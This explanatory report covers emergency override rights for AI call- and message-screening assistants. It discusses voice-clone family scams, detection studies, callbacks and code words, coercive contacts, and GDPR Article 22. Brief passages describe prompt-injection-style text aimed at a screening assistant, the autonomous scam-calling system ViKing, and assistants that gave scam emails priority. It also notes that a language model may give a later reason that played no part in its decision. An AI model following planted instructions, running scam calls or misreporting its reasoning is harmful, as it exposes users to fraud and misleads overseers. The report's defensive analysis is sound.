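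Auto mode still applies a user's narrower rules before it makes its own estimate. It suspends very broad rules until the user leaves auto mode, because they would let commands skip the check altogether. Apple's approach instead always follows the user's explicit choice. Anthropic's approach protects a user who allowed too much in a hurry, but it ignores something he asked for. For a phone, Apple's is probably better when the rule names one person, since a man who allows his sister's calls knows roughly what he has agreed to. A second check is easier to justify for a rule like "let everyone through", which he may have set for one afternoon and forgotten.

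A coding agent's permissions can also shrink automatically. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, it goes back to asking the user for permission. An assistant could likewise ask the recipient to review a contact's override after he has marked three of that person's calls as unnecessary. He would still decide whether to keep the override, but he wouldn't have to remember to review it.

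### Reviewing and expiring override rights

The hospitals' main problem, a log too large to read, need not arise at home. In the earlier example, a man's five named contacts used the override for three emergencies and 60 needless calls a year. That is 63 entries, slightly more than one a week, so he could read a month's worth in a minute. For each entry, the assistant could list the caller and the reason given, and ask whether he was glad to get the call.

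His answers would record things he is unlikely to remember. In that example, a third needless call in a year made a friend's override not worth having. People don't keep count of such calls in their heads, and they tend to remember the ones that stood out, such as a call that woke them on their birthday.

Reviews also need a way to end old permissions, but cancelling any override that a contact hasn't used for a year would work badly. Each of the first five contacts has 0.6 emergencies a year on average. If these happen at random, a given contact has about a 55% chance of having none in a year. A contact who uses the override only in emergencies would therefore be more likely than not to lose it, while one who uses it for trivial things, such as football scores, would keep it.

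An occasional reminder with the recipient's list in it would work better. If he doesn't respond, a right that only makes the phone ring should probably continue, because an unnecessary call does little harm and a sister may be counting on it. A right to read his messages or change his settings should lapse, since the wrong person could do much more damage with it. The reminder should also describe what each person can do. In a usability study for *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, where patients controlled access to their own health records, the main challenge was keeping them informed about the consequences of sharing.

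Some rights can be granted with an end date. Ferreira and Lenzini, in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation in Role-based Access Control for Healthcare*, distinguish break-the-glass access from delegation, which transfers rights temporarily. A parent could delegate to a babysitter the right to make the phone ring, with that right expiring at midnight. The babysitter wouldn't have to claim an emergency, and the parent wouldn't have to remember to remove her from the list.

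### People who gave up

All these logs show how often people used an override, but not whether they needed to. In Porto, staff abandoned 2,537 attempts to open a genetic report after seeing the warning. Some were probably curious and changed their minds. Others may have been treating the patient and stopped to avoid the paperwork, and an access log doesn't record any resulting harm to the patient's treatment. A successful attempt doesn't prove that the reader needed the report, either.

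Phone logs have the same gap. If a neighbour reaches the assistant, hears that the recipient is unavailable and hangs up, the log records a short call from an unknown number. Someone would have to ask the neighbour whether the call mattered. An assistant could do this for a few calls a month by texting the caller the next day, but it could not text callers who withhold their numbers, including the transplant coordinator.

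The hospital figures are also a poor guide to how often relatives would use an override. Staff in Porto signed in under their own names, saw a warning about the law and knew that their employer might investigate. A sister who wakes her brother unnecessarily risks only an argument, so she may use an override more freely. But she may also need it less often, because she has one brother to think about and some reason to let him sleep, while a doctor may have dozens of patients and no time to request access properly. Nobody has published records that show which effect is larger.

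## Reported abuse: impersonators, coercive contacts and manipulated assistants

A man who lets his sister's calls override his assistant's filter at night may lose some sleep if she calls for no good reason. He could lose his savings if a scammer imitates her voice, because the override helps the scammer reach him too. Other people can abuse the assistant without impersonating anyone he knows. They may write messages that mislead it, force him to add them to his list of trusted contacts, or call everything urgent. Countermeasures exist for all of these abuses, but most also delay people with real emergencies.

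### Fake family emergencies

In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, or someone helping that relative, and asks for money immediately. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, calls these "distress" scams. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to them in 2025. The report covers them in its chapter on AI because criminals can now clone a relative's voice, and it warns that some have started to imitate close friends too.

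The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the total, and distress scams for about 0.6%. AARP, the American organisation for older people, mentions voice cloning first when it explains the $893 million, which could mislead readers about its share of the losses.

The $5 million figure also doesn't measure how often criminals clone a voice. The National Cybersecurity Alliance describes callers who simply say "It's your grandson", wait for the grandparent to guess a name, and then use that name. The victim will probably find out later that the grandson was safe, but may never know whether the voice came from software or from a stranger crying on a bad line.

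The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, puts reported losses to imposter scams of all kinds at $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Much of this went to people posing as companies or government agencies, and the total doesn't show how much went to people posing as relatives. According to Quartz (2026), about a million people complained, roughly four in five of them had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. If about 200,000 people lost $3.5 billion, the average loss was around $17,500, or 25 times the median, so a fairly small number of very large losses must make up most of the total.

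None of these figures gives the chance that someone with five named contacts will lose money this way. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official says that reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones. People who hang up on a scammer may not report the call. Working out a rate would also require counting the genuine calls from relatives in trouble, which the agencies have no reason to do. Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's may count the same case twice, because the FTC's database takes in reports from other government agencies. The 3% yearly risk of fraud in the earlier example with five contacts therefore remains a guess.

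An override is easiest to steal when the assistant identifies the person who holds it by phone number. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) points out that caller ID is trivial to fake. If a user's sister holds an override, a fraudster who fakes her number gets that override, even if he has never heard of the assistant.

### Recognising a cloned voice

The brother has to judge the caller largely by her voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested how well people do this, using clones of 220 voices made with a commercial service. In one test, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and said whether both were the same person. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were artificial, so the listeners were in much the same position as someone answering a phone.

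The typical listener thought a person and their voice clone were the same speaker in 83% of pairs. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

Knowing that some voices are fake helps only a little. In a second test, Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether each clip was real or AI-generated. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 50 people, and its percentages here come from Live Science. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) uses answers from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with voices from 138 systems. Guessing would score 50% in each column.

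| | Real voices judged correctly | AI voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 42% |
| Müller and Choong | 64% | 71% |

Listeners did better in the last row partly because it includes older systems. Players of the game spotted 61% of the fakes made by commercial systems, which a criminal can easily rent.

Players of the game judged 73% of real voices correctly in a 2021 version and 64% in 2026, while their score on fakes hardly changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of genuine speech. If so, people may now be more likely to hang up on a relative who really is calling. However, the two versions used different recordings, so the newer real clips may have sounded less natural. People playing a game about fakes also expect to hear some, whereas people answering the phone usually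 don't. Müller works partly for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote short scripts closer to scam calls, about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, and had both people and software read them, sometimes calmly and sometimes urgently. The 22 listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or artificial only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Many took pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both. The study used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability to tell the difference.

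All these experiments used strangers' voices. Knowing a voice well, as a brother knows his sister's, might help people spot a fake, but perhaps not by much. In preliminary results from CREST, a British centre for security research, 120 people tried to identify fake recordings of well-known men. They spotted about 73% of the fakes of Linus Sebastian, who has a fairly limited following, but only 63% of those of Donald Trump. Listeners may pay less attention to the sound of a voice when it reminds them of everything they know about the person.

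*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to testing a family scam. It recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, and one member of each pair received a call that used the other's cloned voice and appeared to come from their number. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. Seven pairs are too few to establish a success rate, but the study tests the voice and the number together, which are the cues a phone provides for identifying a caller.

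*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) finds that training people to listen more carefully brings only modest gains. In Müller and Choong's game, where players saw the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that difference may be because the worse players gave up.

Software does better. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time, though this fell to about 84% for fakes from one widely used type of system, and such detectors often fail on fakes from systems they weren't trained on. Even at 94.5% accuracy, most alarms would be false when fraud is rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 calls that seem to come from relatives uses a cloned voice, and that the detector is equally accurate on real and cloned voices. In 1,000 calls, it would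 probably catch the clone, but it would also flag about 55 genuine calls. An assistant could use a flag as a reason to make another check, but it shouldn't end a call because of the flag alone.

### Calling back and code words

The brother's simplest check is to hang up and call his sister on her saved number. A faked number changes only what appears on his screen, so his call will ring her phone. If she answers from her bed, he knows the other caller was lying.

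Calling back fails if a thief has her phone or has persuaded her phone company to move her number to his SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, compared with 191,561 about phishing and spoofing, a category that also includes fake emails. Calling back should still stop far more impostors than it lets through.

A more likely problem is that the sister doesn't answer. She may be asleep, or she may really be in hospital without her phone. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises calling another relative in that case. At three in the morning, that call works only if it can get through the relative's filter, so families who rely on this backup should give one another overrides.

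An assistant could call the sister itself while keeping the first caller on the line, so her brother would learn within about half a minute whether she had picked up. If the emergency was fake, two people would have lost some sleep. If she didn't answer, the assistant should tell him exactly that, because an unanswered call isn't evidence that the first caller is a fraud.

The big advantage of a family code word over calling back is that the sister can use it from any phone. Cloning her voice doesn't reveal the word. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence, and Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* also recommends one. The word has to be hard to guess, which rules out the dog's name if pictures of the dog are online.

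Code words are also easy to forget. In the earlier example with five contacts, there are three real emergencies a year, holding one does 500 units of harm, and fraud does an average of 60 units a year. A code word that stops 90% of frauds would prevent 54 of those units a year, or 18 for each real emergency. But if the assistant turns away every caller who doesn't know the word, the rule does more harm than it prevents once more than 3.6% of real callers get it wrong. If 5% are too frightened to remember it, the rule does 75 units of harm a year, which is 21 more than it prevents.

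One in twenty isn't a pessimistic guess, given that most of the successful users in the password-recovery experiment had to ask which friends they had chosen. People would probably be no better at remembering a code word that their family agreed on at Christmas and never used, and people forget things when they are frightened. A wrong answer should therefore lead to a callback instead of a refusal.

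If a screening assistant asks for the word, the answer ends up in the transcript, which can appear on the locked screen of a Samsung phone. Anyone who saw it there could use the word the next time. The brother should ask for the word himself once he is on the line, or the assistant should check it without displaying or saving it.

### The sister on a borrowed phone

Suppose the sister has been in a car crash abroad and someone has stolen her bag. She borrows a phone, calls her brother from a foreign number, can't remember the code word, and asks him to pay a hospital deposit. He can't reach her on her own phone because the thief has switched it off. She is crying, so she doesn't sound quite like herself.

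A fraudster would make his call look just like a genuine one, so any rule strict enough to stop him will also delay the genuine caller. Better software doesn't solve this as long as the two calls give it the same information.

The sister and the fraudster, however, need different things from the brother. The sister needs him awake straight away, while the fraudster gains nothing until he pays or gives something away. The phone can therefore ring on fairly weak evidence, as long as the strict check happens before he sends any money. He loses some sleep if the caller is a fraud, but if it is his sister, she can talk to him while he checks, although she still has to wait for the deposit.

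In the FTC's figures, a few very large losses make up most of the total, so checking large payments would prevent much of the harm even if nobody checked small ones. For example, a brother might decide in advance to send up to $100 for a taxi without question, but always speak to another relative before sending more.

This plan works only if a man who has just woken up remembers to be careful. A warning could help him. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* tested spoken warnings on 36 blind and 36 sighted people, who heard a short warning, a longer one about the context of the call, or none. Its main conclusion was that users heed the warnings. But if the assistant warned him about every unfamiliar number, he would soon learn to ignore it, as coders did with permission prompts. It could warn him only when a caller claims to be one of his contacts but uses a number that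 isn't theirs.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance also tells people to hang up if a caller asks them to keep the emergency secret. Such a request is a useful warning sign, though a real sister might well make it too.

### Scam messages marked as important

An assistant can itself aid a scam. Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (August 2024) reported that a test version of Apple's software was giving priority labels to phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The software seemed to rate an email's importance only by its text, ignoring the sender's address.

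Users were still reporting the problem after Apple released the software to the public. ProPakistani's *Apple Intelligence is Making Scam Messages Appear Legitmate on iPhones* (January 2025) described an iPhone owner whose phone prioritized a scam email claiming that he owed $465. A press report in the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm involving AI, includes a complaint from Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University of Queensland. His phone had marked a scam email as a priority and summarized it as a security matter.

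These reports rest on a handful of screenshots, but they show how the mistake happens. Scammers make messages sound urgent to frighten people, and software that looks for urgent wording picks out the same messages, so it can promote a scam without anyone deliberately attacking it. The reports don't show what share of scam messages the software promoted, or whether anyone lost money as a result.

Summaries may make impersonation harder to spot. Clumsy wording and an odd address give the reader reasons to doubt an email, but a one-line summary in the phone's own typeface hides most of these signs. The owner may also assume that the phone has checked the message.

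Someone who knows that an assistant will read a message first can also write it to influence the assistant, for example by including text that looks like an instruction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models guard against this. But a model that ignores "deliver this at once" can still treat as true a false claim that the recipient's child is ill, because it has to give some weight to what a message says when judging whether the message matters.

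### Checking who sent it

The text alone often can't show how urgent a message is, because the same words mean different things from different senders. Suppose that 5% of real emails from a bank say that the customer must act today, and 80% of fake ones do. Those words then multiply the odds that the email is fake by 16, so an assistant that raises the email's priority because of them is making a mistake. But if a message from the user's sister's own account says "call me today", that is a good reason to ring.

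An assistant should therefore work out who sent a message before it gives much weight to the wording. The sender's identity could set the highest priority available to the message, and the text could then determine whether the message gets it. "Mum is in hospital" would ring the phone if it came from the sister's account. From an unknown sender, a message would go no further than the top of the held list, however alarming its wording, or the assistant could ask the sender a question.

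The best evidence of a sender's identity is an authenticated account, because the sender had to sign in and the provider confirms that each message came from that account. The name at the top of an email is much weaker evidence because the sender can type anything there. Authentication shows only that the message came from the account the recipient chose to trust. The sender may still be dishonest, since a fraudster can open an account in his own name.

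A thief who gets into the sister's account also gets her override. The assistant could suspend the override for a day whenever someone signs in from a new device, which would give her time to notice the break-in. But she may be using a new device because she has just lost her old one, possibly in the emergency she is calling about. Suspending only the wider rights, such as reading held messages, would be safer for her and still prevent most kinds of damage.

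Limiting strangers' ability to interrupt can also delay urgent messages. Apple gives a text about an early pickup from daycare as an example of a message that its Reduce Interruptions mode should let through. A supply teacher may send that text from her own phone. If only the daycare's account can reach the parent, the text is held back and the child has to wait. A large school can set up an account for its staff, but a childminder with four children may not have one.

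### Contacts the recipient can't refuse

Account authentication does not protect against a violent husband, because he is who he claims to be. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Diana Freed and colleagues, 2018) studied technology in intimate partner abuse, based on 89 participants. Many of the abusers it describes had little technical skill. They used a partner's phone or account through its normal user interface, often because they already knew the password or owned the device. The study calls this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary".

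An override right fits this pattern well. Suppose a woman's husband tells her to give him one so that he can always reach her. The phone records that she granted it, but not that she was afraid to refuse. If he calls at midnight and she doesn't answer, she can no longer say that her phone was on silent. He can also check her phone at breakfast to see whether his name is still on the list, and he may punish her if she has removed it.

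Relatives and carers can apply pressure without violence. An old man who depends on his daughter for shopping and medicines may let her set up his phone, and she may give herself every available right. The settings would look the same whether he is glad of the help or wants her to stop reading his messages but is afraid that she will stop coming.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature could also give a controlling husband very private information to use against his wife. If he is her contact, he could be notified that she may be in danger of self-harm. He has to accept the role first, but that requirement won't stop a husband who wants to monitor her.

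Figures for this kind of abuse are even harder to find than those for fraud. The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, but that category doesn't show how many were about partners, and many people who live with an abuser wouldn't file a complaint on a website. *A Stalker's Paradise* is a qualitative study, so it can explain how abuse happens but not how common it is. It didn't cover override rights, so the examples here extend its findings to a new setting.

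### Ending an override quietly

A recipient under pressure needs to be able to remove a contact without the assistant telling that person. If Anna removes her abusive husband, for example, a message telling him he can no longer reach her in an emergency could put her in danger. It is usually kinder to tell a harmless contact, such as a sister, who might otherwise rely on her lost override in a crisis. The assistant could ask Anna each time whether to notify the person and stay silent by default, since she can still phone her sister herself but can't take back a notice to her husband.

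Silence offers only limited protection, because he can test the override by calling Anna at night. If he hears the same ringing tone whether or not her phone is sounding, one missed call proves little, since she may have slept through it, but ten would be stronger evidence. He can also look at her settings. An assistant could keep his name on the visible list while ignoring his override, but if he worked that out, he would know she had tried to deceive him. Only Anna can judge whether that is safer than leaving his override active.

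Expiry dates also help, because if every override ends after six months, his ends without Anna having to remove it, and she can blame the software. But he can make her renew it, and an expiry date for everyone would also end her sister's override. Offering an end date whenever someone adds a contact would be a reasonable compromise. Saying "It only lets me do three months" might get Anna out of an argument, but only if the software really has that limit, since he may check that too.

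The most dependable protection against a coercive contact is to limit what an override can do. If it can only make the phone ring, a contact who bullies the user into granting it still gains no access to her location, messages or settings. This works only if the phone doesn't offer wider rights on the same screen, where the contact could insist on those too. A waiting period before a wider right takes effect gives her time to cancel it, though the contact can watch her meanwhile.

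A coercive contact can still harass someone by calling thirty times in a night. The assistant could let through two of the contact's calls in an hour and treat the rest like any other calls. In a real emergency, the recipient has usually picked up by the second call. The limit would disadvantage some genuine callers, such as a woman who might need five tries to wake her brother.

The monthly record of who used an override helps an ordinary user tidy his list. Anna could use hers to show the police that her husband called thirty times, but if he saw it, he would also learn that her sister rang at two in the morning, and he might ask why. She should be able to hide or delete entries and keep a copy somewhere he can't reach.

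Apple's Safety Check, added to iPhones in 2022, is meant for people in this position. It shows a user which people and apps have access to her information, and lets her stop sharing with them individually or all at once. A button closes the screen quickly in case someone walks in. Apple warns that other people may notice when the sharing stops, so a woman in danger may want to talk to a support organisation before using it. Safety Check mainly covers who can see her information, so she would need to check Emergency Bypass and the allowed people in each Focus separately to see who can wake her.

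### Senders who call everything urgent

People also overuse overrides without meaning any harm. In the forum thread *How can I stop Apple Intelligence from waking me up?* (2025), an iPhone owner complained that a delivery email from the online shop AliExpress, about 25 pairs of white socks, had set off their phone and watch at four in the morning. Another user replied that Apple's AI had probably let the email through because the owner had switched on Intelligent Breakthrough during sleep.

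The email apparently did come from the shop, so checking the sender's identity wouldn't have helped. The assistant needed a way to determine that nothing this shop sends is worth waking anyone for. The owner could set an explicit rule, and a better default would prevent companies from breaking through a Sleep Focus unless the owner had allowed them to. A few people would then miss something useful, such as a 4 a.m. message from an airline about a cancelled 7 a.m. flight.

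Friends who exaggerate need gentler treatment. Suppose a friend marks 21 calls as urgent but only one is, so each flagged call has about a 5% chance of being urgent. If missing an urgent call is 200 times as bad as a needless interruption, the phone should ring whenever that chance is above about 0.5%, so his flag should still make it ring. At night, when an interruption may do 20 times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 9%. The assistant could therefore accept his flag during the day and ask him a question at night.

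A fixed allowance, such as two urgent flags a month, would be simpler and might make senders more careful, but emergencies often come in quick succession. A friend whose father is dying could use both flags in one evening and have none left for the most important call.

Businesses have more to gain from getting past a screening assistant, and they can test what works on thousands of phones. A salesman who truthfully explains why he is calling often won't get through, so he has a reason to say something vague, such as "It's about your account". The transcript then contains no outright lie, but the recipient learns only after answering that the call is about a new tariff.

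Call screening also depends on answers taking up a person's time. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a research system that combines a language model, an artificial voice and a phone connection to carry out scam calls by itself. In controlled tests, it got people to reveal sensitive information at a substantial rate. A sales company could use similar software to answer screening questions all day. The everyday questions that Pandit and colleagues used against recordings would work less well on such software, which could presumably answer many of them.

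An assistant could respond by tracking businesses instead of phone numbers. A company that gives "It's about your account" as its reason for calling would have to use a verified business account, and if enough recipients marked its calls as misleading, the assistant would stop accepting its reasons, even for calls from a new number. But a plumber who has never set up such an account would fail the check. So would a transplant coordinator who withholds her number, unless the phone network could confirm that the call came from a hospital without showing the patient the number.

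## Data protection law and the right to human intervention

Someone who misses a job interview because an assistant held the invitation may want a person at the company behind the assistant to review what happened. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to such a review for some automated decisions. Lawmakers wrote it with banks and employers in mind. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on a filtering assistant, so applying the article to held messages involves some guesswork.

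### The tests in Article 22

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of someone's personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Human intervention means review by someone who can change the outcome. If the company relies on a law, that law must contain safeguards.

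In a December 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency (C-634/21), the Court explained what counts as a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the woman might get no explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

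Two companies can split a filter in the same way. If one firm scores messages for urgency and another firm's app holds back any that score below a threshold, the first firm may be the one making the decision.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that takes a forbidden decision breaks the law even if the person affected never complains.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely approves what the software suggests. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the human needs the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found that human involvement in some of those cases was little more than symbolic.

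Whether the recipient or the software decides how to handle a call may depend on the time of day. A recipient who is awake, reads the transcript and lets the caller go to voicemail has decided for himself, but if he is asleep, the software decides alone. A rule he sets to hold everything from one address is also his decision, which the software only carries out. A general setting such as "screen unknown callers" leaves most of the deciding to the software.

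### Three held messages

Suppose an assistant moves three emails into a folder that a man doesn't open for two weeks. One is a friend's invitation to dinner on Saturday. Another is his landlord's notice that the rent will rise by €100 a month unless he objects within 14 days. The third is a company's offer of a job interview, which he must accept by Wednesday.

After SCHUFA, a court would probably accept that holding each email was a decision, and the software made all three without him. It is harder to say whether the effects were serious enough. Under the 2018 guidelines, that depends on whether a decision could considerably affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples include decisions about credit, health care and access to a job.

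The dinner invitation fails this test. He misses an evening out and has to apologise.

The landlord's notice is a harder case. In many legal systems a notice takes effect once it arrives somewhere the tenant could be expected to look, so the deadline may pass while the email sits in the folder. But the legal effect comes from the notice rather than from the assistant's decision to hold it. The man has a stronger argument that the decision affected him in a similarly significant way, since the missed deadline costs him €1,200 in the first year. The company would answer that he could have opened the folder. That answer is fair if the assistant showed him a list of held emails every evening, but weak if it told him nothing needed his attention.

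The interview offer gives him his best case. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, give online recruitment without human involvement as an example of what Article 22 covers. But that example concerns an employer's software rejecting an applicant, and this employer wanted to meet him. He could argue from SCHUFA that practical consequences matter: if employers nearly always drop candidates who don't reply, a candidate whose offer is held will lose the job about as reliably as a borrower with a bad score is refused a loan. A court might instead treat the email like a letter lost in the post.

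| Held message | Likely effect | Does Article 22 apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner invitation | A missed evening | Almost certainly not | Very little |
| Landlord's notice | A higher rent he could have opposed | Possibly | Whether he had a fair chance to see it in time |
| Interview offer | A lost chance of a job | Quite possibly | Whether the assistant only held the offer or also declined it |

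If the assistant had declined the interview because his calendar looked full, the company would struggle to argue that this was only a delay.

### When a company may let software decide

Even if Article 22 applies, the company can hold messages automatically on one of the permitted grounds. Its argument that the filter is necessary for the contract is fairly strong if the recipient asked for it, because automatic sorting is the service, and employing people to read his email would be slower and far more intrusive. The argument is weaker if the company switched the filter on in an update.

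Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the user, so a default setting can't provide it. In Planet49 (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box isn't even ordinary consent. A company that turns filtering on for everyone would therefore have to rely on its contract with users to justify any decision with serious effects.

A company also may not base an Article 22 decision on health data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A transplant coordinator who tells a patient's assistant why she is calling gives it health data about him. If the assistant uses that data to decide whether to wake him, the company should have asked for his explicit consent when he set up the assistant.

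### What explanation the company owes

A recipient who wants to contest a decision has to know how the software reached it. In February 2025, the Court set out what companies must explain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated check found her credit too poor.

She was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company could show how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

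For the interview offer, a useful explanation might be that the man had never written to the sender, that the email linked to an unfamiliar booking site, and that the assistant would have delivered the email if he had contacted the employer before. He can act on this explanation, but he learns nothing from being told that "our AI gave this message a low priority".

Assistants built on large language models make this duty harder to meet. If the company asks the model a week later why it held the email, the model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The company should therefore record the model's inputs and scores at the time of the decision. The man also needs a list of held messages, because he can't ask for an explanation until he knows that the assistant held something.

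### Whether the sender can claim too

The GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, and an assistant processes the sender's number, words and perhaps voice. If a woman calls her brother from a borrowed phone after a crash abroad and his assistant holds back the call, she may suffer more from that decision than he does.

Under a strict reading, accepting her claim would mean that the company could not hold her call automatically unless some law allowed it, because it has no contract with her and she hasn't consented to anything. That would be odd, since her brother was always free not to pick up. A court could avoid this result by treating the decision as one about his attention that affects her only indirectly, but then the person with the most urgent need would have no right to review.

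A company that sends a message can't claim under the GDPR, which protects only individuals. An individual landlord could in principle, but would have trouble showing that the delay harmed him.

The sister couldn't use the GDPR against her brother either. It doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, and the recitals give correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. The Court reads this household exemption narrowly. In Ryneš (2014), it refused to apply the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A recipient who posted his callers' transcripts online would probably lose the exemption, and so would a self-employed plumber whose assistant answers calls from customers, for those calls.

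### When the provider is responsible

The household exemption protects the recipient but not the company that provides the software. The company's duties under Article 22 depend on whether it is a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A company that sorts messages on its own servers, chooses what counts as important and uses the messages to improve its product is very likely a controller. If it filters an employer's calls on the employer's instructions, the employer is normally the controller and the company a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf.

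Responsibility is less clear when the software runs entirely on the phone and the company never receives the messages. The company could argue that it only sold the recipient a tool. But the Court held in 2018 that the Jehovah's Witnesses could be jointly responsible for notes their members took while preaching from door to door, even though the organisation had no access to them. A phone company likewise decides how its filter works, and can change it for millions of people with an update. However, the Witnesses organised the preaching for their own purposes, while a phone company may have no use of its own for the filter's output.

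If the company isn't a controller and the recipient is exempt, nobody has to provide a human review. Keeping messages on the phone protects privacy best, but it may also give people the weakest claim to have a person review a mistake.

### Which defaults the GDPR regulates

Article 25(2) requires data protection by default. If the user changes nothing, the controller may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This limits how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

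The company should therefore delete call-screening transcripts after a reasonable time unless the recipient chooses to keep them, and it shouldn't let named contacts read them by default. Samsung's screening can show a hospital's reason for calling on a locked screen, which is hard to justify if anyone nearby can read it.

Article 25(2) doesn't settle whether a second call from the same number should ring. Ringing and staying silent may both use the same data, the caller's number and the time of the last call, so a designer can comply with the article and still choose a default that lets the patient sleep through a kidney offer. The article does matter for more elaborate emergency channels, such as an assistant that checks the recipient's location to judge whether a call is urgent, because the designer would have to show that the check is necessary.

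A draft of 21 May 2026 from the Council of the EU would extend this duty to processors, so a firm that only runs the filter for another company would also have to build in suitable defaults.

### A review comes after the harm

The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request under Article 22, which the company can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. The kidney patient wouldn't find the hospital's message until the kidney had been offered to someone else. Even if the company answered his request within an hour, it could only admit the mistake and change how the assistant treats such calls. If the company broke the law, he may be able to claim compensation, but he'd have to prove his loss, and he might not have accepted that kidney.

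An emergency channel works while the kidney is still available, whereas a review can happen only after somebody notices the mistake. The landlord's notice falls between these two cases. If the man finds it on the third day, he can object to the rent himself and doesn't need a reviewer. If he finds it on the fifteenth, a reviewer at the software company can't extend the landlord's deadline.

Article 22 requires the company to provide "at least" human intervention, so a regulator could reasonably argue that suitable safeguards for a filter include a way for urgent callers to get through. But the article doesn't mention such a channel, and no company could predict from the text whether a rule that lets someone through after two calls in three minutes would satisfy it.

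A review can also reduce the man's privacy. Article 22 requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so a company employee might have to read his private email. He knows better than any employee whether he wanted it. For most held messages, a button that releases the message and corrects the filter would serve him better than a review.

The seriousness test at least keeps the number of reviews manageable. Suppose an assistant holds 40 calls a week for each of ten million people, they contest 1% of the held calls, and each review takes five minutes. The company would need more than 8,000 full-time reviewers. If only one held call in 10,000 has serious effects and people contest all of those, it would need about 83. But the company would still have to identify the serious cases, and if it used software to do this, the software could repeat the mistake it made in holding the call.

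### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 19 November 2025 as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, would rewrite the article. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention.

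The proposal would also replace the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions under certain conditions. The law firm Kennedys considered the changes a clarification and expected them to pass. The digital rights group EDRi objected in *Beyond Simplification* that the changes would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that human intervention could become a formality.

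The change of form would matter little. A rule that forbids automated decisions except on three grounds allows the same decisions as one that permits them only on those grounds, although judges might decide a doubtful case differently. The change to the contract ground matters more. Under the present text, a borrower can argue that a bank with plenty of loan officers doesn't need to decide by software alone, and the proposal would remove that argument. This change would make little difference to message filters, since hardly anyone would offer to have staff read the messages instead.

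The member states have pushed back. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the May draft restored the right "not to be subject". That draft kept the Commission's point about contracts but moved it to a recital, which can guide judges without binding them as an article does.

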